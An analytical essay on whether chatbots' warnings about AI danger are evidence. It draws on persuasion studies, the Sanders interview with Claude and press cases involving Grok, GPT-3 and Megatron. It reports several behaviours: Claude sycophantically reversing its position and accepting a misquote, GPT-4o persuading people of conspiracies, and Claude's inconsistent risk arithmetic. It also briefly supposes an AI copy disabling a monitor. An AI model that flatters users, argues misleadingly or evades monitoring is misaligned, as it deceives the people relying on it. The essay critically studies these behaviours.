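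One participant believed that aliens had visited a shopping mall in Miami, because so many police officers responded to what the media called a fight among juveniles. The chatbot replied that police often send many officers when a situation might escalate, and that people can fake videos. The participant's belief fell from 78 to 12 on a 100-point scale. An explanation like this may last longer than an opinion about tax because it answers a question that bothered the person. A warning about AI involves both explanations and policy opinions, so someone might remember how an AI could evade its controls long after losing interest in a law to prevent it.

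A chatbot can also strengthen belief in conspiracy theories. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 2,724 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and GPT-4o was randomly assigned to argue for or against it. The first of three experiments used a version of the model without its safeguards. Arguing for the theory raised belief by 13.7 points on a 100-point scale, and arguing against it lowered belief by 12.1 points. The difference in size between the two effects could be due to chance. In both directions, GPT-4o with its safeguards was about as persuasive as the version without them.

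People also liked the misleading chatbot more, rating its arguments as stronger and its manner as more collaborative, and their trust in AI rose more after talking to it. This may be partly because it agreed with a theory they already half believed. But the honest chatbot produced very large changes, of 40 points or more, in 16% of people, compared with 8% for the misleading one.

So the fact that a chatbot has convinced someone is poor evidence that it was right. Suppose a chatbot arguing that a new AI system is dangerous would convince 40% of its listeners whether the system was dangerous or safe. Being convinced would then have a likelihood ratio of 1, so Ruth should not become more worried just because the chatbot convinced her. She would need to check its claims or ask somebody who could.

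Costello and colleagues found that GPT-4o became much worse at promoting conspiracy theories when they told it to use only accurate arguments. If a chatbot under a similar rule convinced 40% of people of a real danger but only 20% of an imaginary one, the likelihood ratio would rise to 2. But listeners could rely on that ratio only if they knew the rule was in place.

False beliefs were also easy to undo. After the misleading conversations, the researchers told people about the deception and had another AI correct the false claims, and belief in the theory fell to slightly below its starting level. A second chatbot might undo an honest warning in much the same way, for example if a rival company's AI told people not to worry about AI.

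### A chatbot that argues AI could kill everyone

In 2025, a small group of campaigners put a chatbot online to convince ordinary people that AI is likely to kill everyone. Visitors enter their age and profession, then type a question or a reason they think the danger is exaggerated, or choose from a list of common questions. The makers gave the chatbot's model long background instructions to help it account for the difficulty of the problem and answer each person's particular objection. They have kept these instructions private because somebody could adapt them for less honest purposes.

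The chatbot's makers ask visitors for their age and profession partly to tailor its answers and partly to learn which arguments work on which groups, so that they can eventually make better advertisements for a mass audience. Tailoring probably helps little, since personal details added less than half a point in the 2025 experiments. Learning which arguments work is a reasonable use of a chatbot even if it convinces hardly anyone, because visitors tell it exactly what they doubt.

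There is little evidence that the chatbot works. Its makers judged about a third of its answers to be basically perfect, but that judgment doesn't measure the answers' effect on people. They also collected scores from visitors, and most of the zeros seem to have come from people who were already convinced. Visitors who arrived through advertisements had the same median score as visitors overall but a higher average. If the scores reflect how much people felt the chatbot had changed their minds, they have the weakness that Graham and Coppock found in asking people directly about a change of mind.

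Even with better questions, the results would depend on who answers them. Suppose that 10,000 people see an advertisement for the chatbot, 200 click on it, 40 finish a conversation and 20 say that it convinced them. Those 20 are half of the people who finished, but only 0.2% of those who saw the advertisement. Some of them may have clicked because the subject already worried them, and without a control group nobody can tell how many would have held the same view anyway.

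One commenter suggested using Existential Risk Observatory's before-and-after question about the causes of human extinction. That would be an improvement, but there would still be no control group. The makers could easily add one by sending a random half of the people who click to a chatbot on another subject, such as antibiotic resistance, and then asking everyone the same questions about AI. This would show whether the conversation about AI had changed people's minds, though only among those who click on such advertisements.

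Some early users reported problems that would matter in such a test. One said the site was so obviously meant to convince him that it put him on his guard. Another asked a short question and got a long block of text, which may persuade paid study participants but could drive others away. A third told the chatbot that building advanced AI was like playing Russian roulette with five of the six chambers loaded, and that people should stop. The chatbot kept arguing that all six were loaded. He already supported the policy its makers presumably want, so they had nothing to gain from the argument.

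The makers also say that the chatbot sometimes becomes sycophantic in long conversations. A persuasive AI that starts agreeing with its user would weaken its warning for the people who argue back the longest.

No randomised experiment appears to have tested a chatbot that argues about AI risk or AI regulation. Some of the 707 issues in the 2025 study may have touched on AI, but its main results combine all the issues. A chatbot could probably change people's views on AI policy about as much as on other policies. The average effect might be somewhat smaller, because most people already say they are worried, and conversations in the 2025 study had the largest effect on people who disagreed at the start. People might also trust a chatbot more or less when its subject is AI, as with labelled messages, and they can ask it about its motives during the conversation.

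### Who would have the conversation

The people in these experiments were paid to take surveys. Ben Tappin, a psychologist at the London School of Economics (LSE) who co-led the 2025 study, and his co-authors think that getting people to take part may be the main limit on AI persuasion in practice. According to LSE, they point out that chatbots are most persuasive in long conversations full of information, which may also be the hardest kind to get people to have in real life. Few people would choose to spend nine minutes debating tax policy or human extinction with a chatbot.

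A warning's reach can matter more than its persuasiveness. If 10 people in a town of 1,000 discuss AI danger with a chatbot and each person's opinion moves 10 points, the town's average moves 0.1 points. If 500 people hear a short radio warning and each moves only 1 point, the average moves 0.5 points. PsyPost describes a study in the *Journal of Experimental Political Science* which found that traditional campaign methods currently scale better than chatbots for political persuasion.

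On the other hand, Hackenburg and colleagues wrote in 2026 that hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. If 1% of 300 million weekly users asked about the dangers of AI, that would be 3 million conversations a week. Many participants in the 2025 experiments also kept talking after they had earned their fee, so they must have found the conversation at least tolerable.

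However, these would mostly be people who had thought to ask, and their chatbot would be answering a question, not trying to persuade them. To reach everyone else, it would have to raise the subject itself with people who wanted help with something like a recipe or a spreadsheet. The company that runs the chatbot decides whether it does this, because the company can control what its models will and won't argue for. A company might hesitate to frighten its customers, and customers who don't like being interrupted could switch to a chatbot that doesn't raise the subject.

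Regular use could also make up for fading effects. Someone who talks to a chatbot every day could hear about AI danger many times, whereas most participants in these experiments discussed an issue only once. Each conversation might add to the effect of earlier ones, or it might only restore what had faded since the last one. People might also tire of the subject and stop listening. Researchers have not yet tested which of these happens.

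## Cases in which AI systems have spoken about the dangers of AI

AI systems have spoken publicly about the dangers of AI several times since 2020, usually because a politician, journalist or event organiser asked them to. These cases show how people got the AI system to give a warning, which greatly affects the warning's value as evidence, but they can't show how much it influenced its audience.

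### The Sanders interview

On 19 March 2026, Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, published a nine-minute video of himself interviewing Claude. Carvão (2026) describes Sanders sitting at one end of a long conference table, facing a smartphone on a microphone stand. Aiello (2026), in *Bernie Sanders Had a Long Conversation With AI. Reddit Didn’t Hold Back*, mentions a dark room, slightly sinister music and a voice for Claude that sounds like a young woman's. The video had about 2.6 million views when she wrote. Its caption called what Claude said about the dangers of AI "shocking" and said it "should wake us up", so Sanders was presenting it as a warning from a machine.

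Most of the warning was about privacy. Claude said companies record what people browse and buy, where they go and how long they pause on a web page, then use AI to build detailed profiles of them. When Sanders asked why, Claude replied, "Money, Senator." According to IBTimes UK, Claude also said political campaigns use such profiles to find voters' weak points, such as worries about money, and send them messages that other voters never see. Sanders asked how people could trust AI companies with their data, and Claude said they couldn't.

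Sanders then asked about a moratorium on new data centres for AI, which he already supported. In his office's February statement, *Yes. We Need a Moratorium On Data Center Construction*, he recalled proposing one a few months earlier. Claude answered that a moratorium would buy time, but that targeted rules might be stronger, such as requiring companies to get explicit consent before collecting data and giving people a right to delete their data.

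Sanders objected that AI companies were spending hundreds of millions of dollars on politics to prevent those safeguards. He said Claude's approach might be better, but "it ain't going to happen", and asked again whether a moratorium made sense. Claude told him he was "absolutely right", said it had been "naive about the political reality" and called a moratorium a pragmatic response.

Sanders had given Claude a reason to change its answer, and the reason had some basis. IBTimes UK notes that in August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, announced $100 million for a political group opposed to strict AI regulation. A human adviser might also change a recommendation after learning that it could not pass. But a good adviser would probably have asked why companies that could block a consent rule couldn't also block a moratorium, which might cost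 them more. Claude did not ask, and its complete agreement looks like sycophancy, although one exchange can't prove that.

### How people took the interview

Many viewers treated Claude's answers as an admission. Vox Populi's *Senator Bernie Sanders* (2026) reposted the video, and one reader commented, "Bernie is right. Claude is right." Claude's change of position encouraged another reader, who wanted legislators to act on what Claude and Sanders had agreed. The reversal seems to have made the warning more convincing to that reader. A third didn't trust Claude at all, saying it was serving its creator and trying to please the customer.

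Some people heard about the interview but not the reversal. The Mary Sue's *‘You really can’t’* called it an "honest yet unsettling talk" and reported that Claude agreed with Sanders about the moratorium, but left out Claude's first answer. A summary quoted in a privacy forum's post, *Sen. Bernie Sanders has chilling conversation about privacy*, called Claude the most advanced AI model in the world. Reddit users pointed out that Sanders had used Sonnet, which is cheaper and faster than Opus, the most powerful version of Claude.

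The best-known criticism came from Mike Masnick, in Techdirt's *Bernie Sanders “Interviewed” A Chatbot To Expose AI’s Secrets*. He wrote that a chatbot is "a mirror, not a source", because it gives frightening or reassuring answers to match the questions. He also thought Claude's answers mixed up data brokers and advertising companies, which track what people browse and buy, with Anthropic, which mainly charges for access to Claude. Laws that treat them all as "AI companies" might not deal properly with any of them.

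To make his point, Masnick told Claude he was writing an article about how silly Sanders' interview was, then interviewed it. Claude agreed that Sanders' questions had almost certainly produced the alarming answers. It defended Anthropic's privacy practices and called its reversal the most revealing part of the video. Masnick told his readers to trust his interview no more than Sanders'.

Masnick may have shown the problem more clearly than he intended when he asked Claude about the moment Sanders told it that it was "being naive". In the exchange Masnick quotes, Claude called itself naive, and Sanders never used the word. Claude didn't correct Masnick and based its answer on his version of events.

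Masnick's interview is a demonstration rather than a controlled test, because he changed both the questions and what he told Claude beforehand. Will Manidis, who founded an AI company, made a cleaner comparison and, according to Gizmodo, found that Claude's answer about data collection depended on who was asking. It told Sanders that the collection was vast, but told a user claiming to be Donald Trump that it was mostly harmless. Chatbots also vary their answers at random, so one answer per name doesn't establish how much the name mattered.

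Criticism came from the right as well. RedState's *‘Old Man Yells at Claude’* complained that Sanders treated generated text almost like sworn testimony, and argued that concerns about data collection are no truer because Claude expresses them. The left-wing journalist Taylor Lorenz, quoted in The Daily Dot's *Bernie Sanders gets Claude to repeat concerns on AI*, compared the video to typing "I'm evil" into a document and getting scared.

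Others thought Sanders had a point. Gizmodo's writer thought it was a bit excessive to present Claude as an insider, but noted that companies do collect and sell people's data and that few politicians were doing anything about it. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Sen. Sanders Talks to Claude About AI and Privacy* (2026), called Claude "actually pretty good on the issues". A reader replied that Claude knew it was talking to Sanders. That is a fair objection to treating its answers as independent, but it doesn't make any of them false.

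Gizmodo also suggested that the interview could be useful even if Claude is unreliable, because if Congress ever questions Dario Amodei about his company's data practices, he will have to say either that Claude is wrong or that it has been more open than he has.

The mirror comparison is slightly too strong, because Claude's first answer on data centres did not reflect what Sanders wanted to hear, and Masnick considered that answer reasonable and balanced. Claude seems to have given an opinion and then dropped it as soon as Sanders objected. The first answer is therefore better evidence of what Claude says under less pressure than the second, which is the one Sanders wanted.

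Nobody appears to have surveyed the video's viewers. The view count shows that many people noticed it, but not how many believed it. The commenters had mostly chosen to read about Sanders, privacy or chatbots. There is also no sign that the interview changed Sanders' policy, since he was already campaigning for the moratorium.

### Earlier cases

In September 2020, the Guardian published an essay by GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, and asked readers in the headline whether they were scared yet. The Next Web's *The Guardian's GPT-3-generated article is everything wrong with AI media hype* (2020) reports that the newspaper told GPT-3 to explain why humans have nothing to fear from AI, and wrote the essay's introduction. Editors then combined paragraphs from several of GPT-3's attempts. According to Press Gazette, some readers complained to the newspaper that this made it hard to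 judge how much of the writing was GPT-3's.

Even so, the essay contained a warning. Nerdist's *Cutting-Edge AI Writes Essay Convincing Us It’s Harmless* quotes GPT-3 as writing that it would "not be able to avoid destroying humankind", because people would program it to pursue misguided goals. The newspaper had asked for the opposite, so sycophancy can't explain this line. But GPT-3 produced a lot of bad text along with the good, and the line probably came from the many stories about murderous robots in the culture it learned from.

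A year later, Megatron, a language model from the chip maker Nvidia, joined Saïd Business School students at the Oxford Union, a debating society, to debate the motion that AI will never be ethical. *We invited an AI to debate its own ethics* (The Next Web, 2021), by the students' course directors Alex Connock and Andrew Stephen, reports that Megatron had learned from English Wikipedia, 63 million news articles and 38 gigabytes of Reddit discussions. Speaking for the motion, Megatron said that the only way to avoid an AI arms race was "to have no AI at all".

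At the organisers' request, Megatron also gave a speech against the motion, saying that AI would be ethical and that it could see a clear path to something better than the best human beings. The organisers reported both speeches, but the warning spread more widely. Lifeboat Foundation's *Reddit-trained artificial intelligence warns researchers about… itself* said that the AI seemed to agree with the motion, and didn't mention the speech against it. The World Economic Forum republished the organisers' article as *Will AI ever be ethical?* (Connock and Stephen, 2021), with a headline that answered "Not according to itself".

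Connock and Stephen also made the warning sound more like a confession by adding "the AIs" in brackets after "We" when their article quoted Megatron's line, "We are not smart enough to make AI ethical." But Megatron had learned to write from human text, in which "we" means people, so the sentence makes more sense as a remark about human programmers. Saïd Business School published the same speech without the brackets. It also quoted Connock as calling the invitation a "gimmick", though a relevant one, and the AI "morally agnostic".

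In July 2023, a United Nations agency held a press conference in Geneva with nine humanoid robots. The robots mostly reassured the reporters, saying they would not take people's jobs or rebel, according to Gulf Times. Ai-Da, a robot that paints portraits, agreed with calls to regulate some AI, while Desdemona, a robot singer, said it did not believe in limitations. Another robot, Sophia, said robots could lead better than humans. After its creator disagreed, it revised its answer to say that humans and AI can achieve great things together (United Nations, *ITU / HUMANOID ROBOT PRESSER*, 2023).

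It is unclear whose words these were. The organisers didn't say how much of the event was scripted, and Newsday reports that a team of writers sometimes supplies Sophia's lines. Another robot there was a remotely operated android. Yet DW's headline, *Robots reassure humans at first AI press conference* (2023), credits the reassurance to the robots, so warnings are not the only statements credited to machines in this way.

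### Asking chatbots about extinction

After the insiders' warnings of September 2026, many journalists and users asked chatbots whether AI would kill everyone. On 14 September, a user on X asked Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, and it said no. The user then told it to play devil's advocate and "be super harsh". Grok replied that AIs would wipe humans out deliberately. When asked to be harsher still, it called people "walking fertilizer". PJ Media's *Hey, Siri! Why Would AI Want to Kill Humanity?* (2026) likened the style to *Star Trek* and *The Matrix*. Someone who saw only the last reply would think that Grok had made a threat.

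Nautilus' *What Grok and Claude Have to Say about the AI Apocalypse* put a similar question to Claude, which said that no one knows and that informed people disagree. Claude also said that companies don't keep their models off the internet because the models might behave differently once they had access, and because a model without access would be worth much less. The article concluded that companies could put safety first by keeping chatbots offline until they understood the risks better. This is a rare case of a chatbot's answer leading someone towards a policy, though the article also told readers not to believe everything Claude said.

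Two newspaper columnists got similar answers from ChatGPT that month but reacted quite differently. ChatGPT told the columnist in Il Foglio's *So, is artificial intelligence dangerous?* (2026) that AI can be dangerous but isn't inevitably so. It listed scams and errors, and mentioned loss of control only at the end. The columnist was suspicious of how quickly the answer came and accused ChatGPT of changing the subject. ChatGPT told the columnist in Cyprus Mail (2026) that it could not decide to destroy humanity, and that the serious concern was more autonomous systems in the future. That columnist called the reply "detailed and compelling".

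A chatbot that admits its limits can also seem evasive. In *WHO WATCHES THE ROBOTS?*, Bello (2026), a 74-year-old lawyer, describes asking ChatGPT to swear to tell the truth. It would only promise to be as accurate as it could, because it might be wrong or make things up. The answer was honest, but Bello dismissed it with a swear word and demanded a yes or no.

Other users have asked a chatbot to estimate the risk and published its answer. One asked Claude Opus how likely it was that a future superintelligent AI would severely harm humanity. Claude multiplied four probabilities, which gives about 15%: that people build such a system (70%), that its goals conflict with human wellbeing (60%), that safety measures fail (50%) and that the system can overpower humanity's defences (70%). Claude then raised the last two without explanation, which brought the result to 27%, and gave a final estimate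 of 30% to 40% to allow for uncertainty.

More uncertainty is a reason to widen a range in both directions. Claude's final range doesn't overlap with the one it had just calculated, so its calculation doesn't support the published figure. The user still found the estimate valuable, partly because it came from an AI.

### What a chatbot's warning is worth

Ruth can use the likelihood ratio to work out how much any of these warnings should change her mind. The rule is

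posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it isn't, so a 10% chance of danger means odds of 1 to 9. Suppose Ruth starts with those odds and asks a chatbot that would warn her 90% of the time if the danger were real and 80% of the time if it weren't. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.8, or 1.125, so a warning changes her odds to 1.125 to 9, a chance of about 11%. If another system would warn her 50% of the time if the danger were real and 5% if it weren't, the ratio is 10, and a warning changes her odds to 10 to 9, a chance of about 53%.

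| | Chatbot that usually warns | System that seldom warns |
|---|---|---|
| Warns if the danger is real | 90% | 50% |
| Warns if it is not | 80% | 5% |
| Ruth's estimate after a warning | 11% | 53% |
| Ruth's estimate after no warning | 5% | 6% |

The system that seldom warns would miss half of all real dangers, but its warnings are much stronger evidence of danger. An answer without a warning would be surprising from the chatbot that usually warns, so if it told Ruth there was nothing to worry about, she should halve her estimate. A warning from it should hardly change her estimate.

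Sycophancy can make the better system the worse one. Suppose that the system that seldom warns gives whatever answer the question suggests 80% of the time and judges independently the other 20%. If Ruth asks it a question that suggests danger, it will warn her 90% of the time if the danger is real (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5) and 81% of the time if it isn't (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.05). The ratio of these rates falls from 10 to 1.11, so a warning raises her estimate only to 11%. Even if the system gives the suggested answer only half the time, her estimate rises to just 14%.

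If the question invites reassurance instead, the same system would warn only when it judged for itself. It would warn 10% of the time if the danger is real and 1% of the time if it isn't. Such warnings would be rare, but they would still be ten times as likely if the danger is real. So a warning that goes against the question is stronger evidence of danger than one that follows it, provided the system has some ability to tell danger from safety. GPT-3's line about destroying humankind went against its instructions, but GPT-3 almost certainly had no such ability.

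Training text can also make a chatbot's warnings weaker evidence of danger, even if the chatbot doesn't tailor its answers to please users. A language model trained on thousands of warnings about AI will tend to repeat them. Novelists and at least some commentators would have written about murderous robots whether or not AI was dangerous. If the model would give the same warning in either case, the warning is not evidence of danger.

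However, some of that text comes from researchers who had good reasons for what they wrote. If Ruth has never read them, a chatbot that accurately summarises their arguments gives her evidence she didn't have, though her brother learns nothing from the same answer if he has read them all. The best reply to Masnick seems to be that a chatbot can show people evidence they hadn't seen, even if it adds none of its own.

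### What could make it worth more

Neutral questions would reduce the effect of sycophancy, but they are hard to write. HotNews.ro's *Am întrebat inteligența artificială cum ar putea ucide omenirea* describes a 230-word question that Business Insider put to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Business Insider told them to treat the scenarios as very uncertain hypotheses but still asked how AI could end human life. Cribb (2026), in *How AI thinks it might end humans*, asked ChatGPT much the same question and got five ways it could happen. The Il Foglio columnist asked only whether AI was dangerous and got a much milder answer.

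It may be easier to ask one question that invites alarm and another that invites reassurance, without giving a name, and count only what the chatbot says in both answers. Very little of Grok's exchange on X would pass this test. Its first reply did say that advanced systems pose real risks if people manage them poorly, so the request to be harsh can't explain that statement. But even neutral questions can't show whether a warning comes from training text, because a chatbot that learned to warn everybody will also warn a neutral questioner.

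Asking the same question many times shows whether an answer is typical. It stops a publisher from printing the most frightening of 20 replies, or an editor from assembling the best parts of several, but it adds little else. If Ruth put the question 20 times to the chatbot that usually warns and got 20 warnings, she would be wrong to multiply the ratios as though the warnings were independent, because they all came from one chatbot answering the same question. Multiplying them would give 1.125²⁰, or about 10.5, and lead her to conclude that the chance of danger was 54%.

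Repetition also measures only one of the two rates in the ratio, how often the chatbot warns in the world as it is. Ruth still needs to know how often it would warn if AI were safe. Researchers could estimate both rates for particular systems by giving a chatbot the records of many AI systems, some of which they had secretly made unsafe, and counting its warnings about each kind. If it warned much more often about the unsafe systems, that would be some reason to believe its warning about a new one. The test would be less informative about dangers that nobody yet knows how to create.

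Agreement between chatbots from different companies may reflect their training and instructions. PJ Media's columnist found that every assistant he asked mentioned "instrumental convergence", the idea that almost any goal gives an AI reasons to avoid being switched off and to gather resources. This idea is standard in writing about AI risk, so any model trained on that writing would be likely to mention it. All four chatbots Business Insider asked said that many experts see human misuse as the more immediate danger, but they had been told to rank the scenarios using the best available expert analysis, so they were reporting the experts' views.

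The Stochastic Parrot's *We Asked Nine AI Models If They Want to Kill Everyone* (2026) reports that all nine said they didn't want to because they didn't want anything. The site is run by machines and used Claude as a judge, so it is a weak source. It does report, however, that Nvidia's model signed its answer as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A likely explanation is that the model had learned from text that Claude wrote. When models are trained on the same books, and perhaps on each other's output, their answers are not independent evidence.

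Even if the chatbots were independent, their agreement would add little if each one warned almost regardless of the danger. Four independent chatbots with a likelihood ratio of 1.125 each would have a combined ratio of 1.6, enough to raise Ruth's estimate from 10% to 15%. If all four were repeating the same text, her estimate would be 11%, the same as after one warning.

Checkable facts are more promising because Ruth doesn't have to trust the chatbot. She could look up whether companies record how long people pause on a web page, and would find that some do. She might also find, as Masnick did, that Claude had blamed the wrong companies. Checking matters because chatbots get even simple things wrong. The Stochastic Parrot says Claude wrote quotations that didn't match their sources, and that the site discovered this only by comparing them with the originals.

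An AI system's warning would be most useful if it revealed a fact that nobody knew before. For example, a system could tell its operators that another copy of it had switched off a monitoring program, and name the file that recorded this. If the file confirmed the claim, the operators would have strong evidence, whatever they thought of the system's motives or training. Claude told Sanders nothing of this kind, since journalists had reported on such data collection for years. A forecast of extinction can't provide such evidence either, because nobody can check it against a record.

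A warning that the developer would rather not hear could also be more credible, as with any statement against the speaker's interest. Claude's remark that nobody can trust companies that profit from personal data is a weak example, because it mostly hurt Anthropic's competitors. Masnick points out that Anthropic doesn't sell data to advertisers, and that it ran Super Bowl advertisements mocking the idea of AI companies that build profiles for advertising.

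A moratorium on data centres would be a real problem for Anthropic, which needs them to train and run Claude, but Claude supported one only after Sanders objected to its first answer. Similarly, Grok called xAI's search for truth "a polite fiction" because a user had asked it to be harsh. A chatbot may say things that embarrass its developer because it is trying hard to please its user, and in that case the embarrassment is not evidence that the statements are true.

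An AI system's warnings about AI would be harder to attribute to its training if its developer had trained it to be reassuring and it kept warning people anyway, regardless of who asked or how they phrased the question. Outsiders would need to know how the developer had trained it, because a company could train a chatbot to sound alarmed as easily as to sound calm. No developer has published a case like this.
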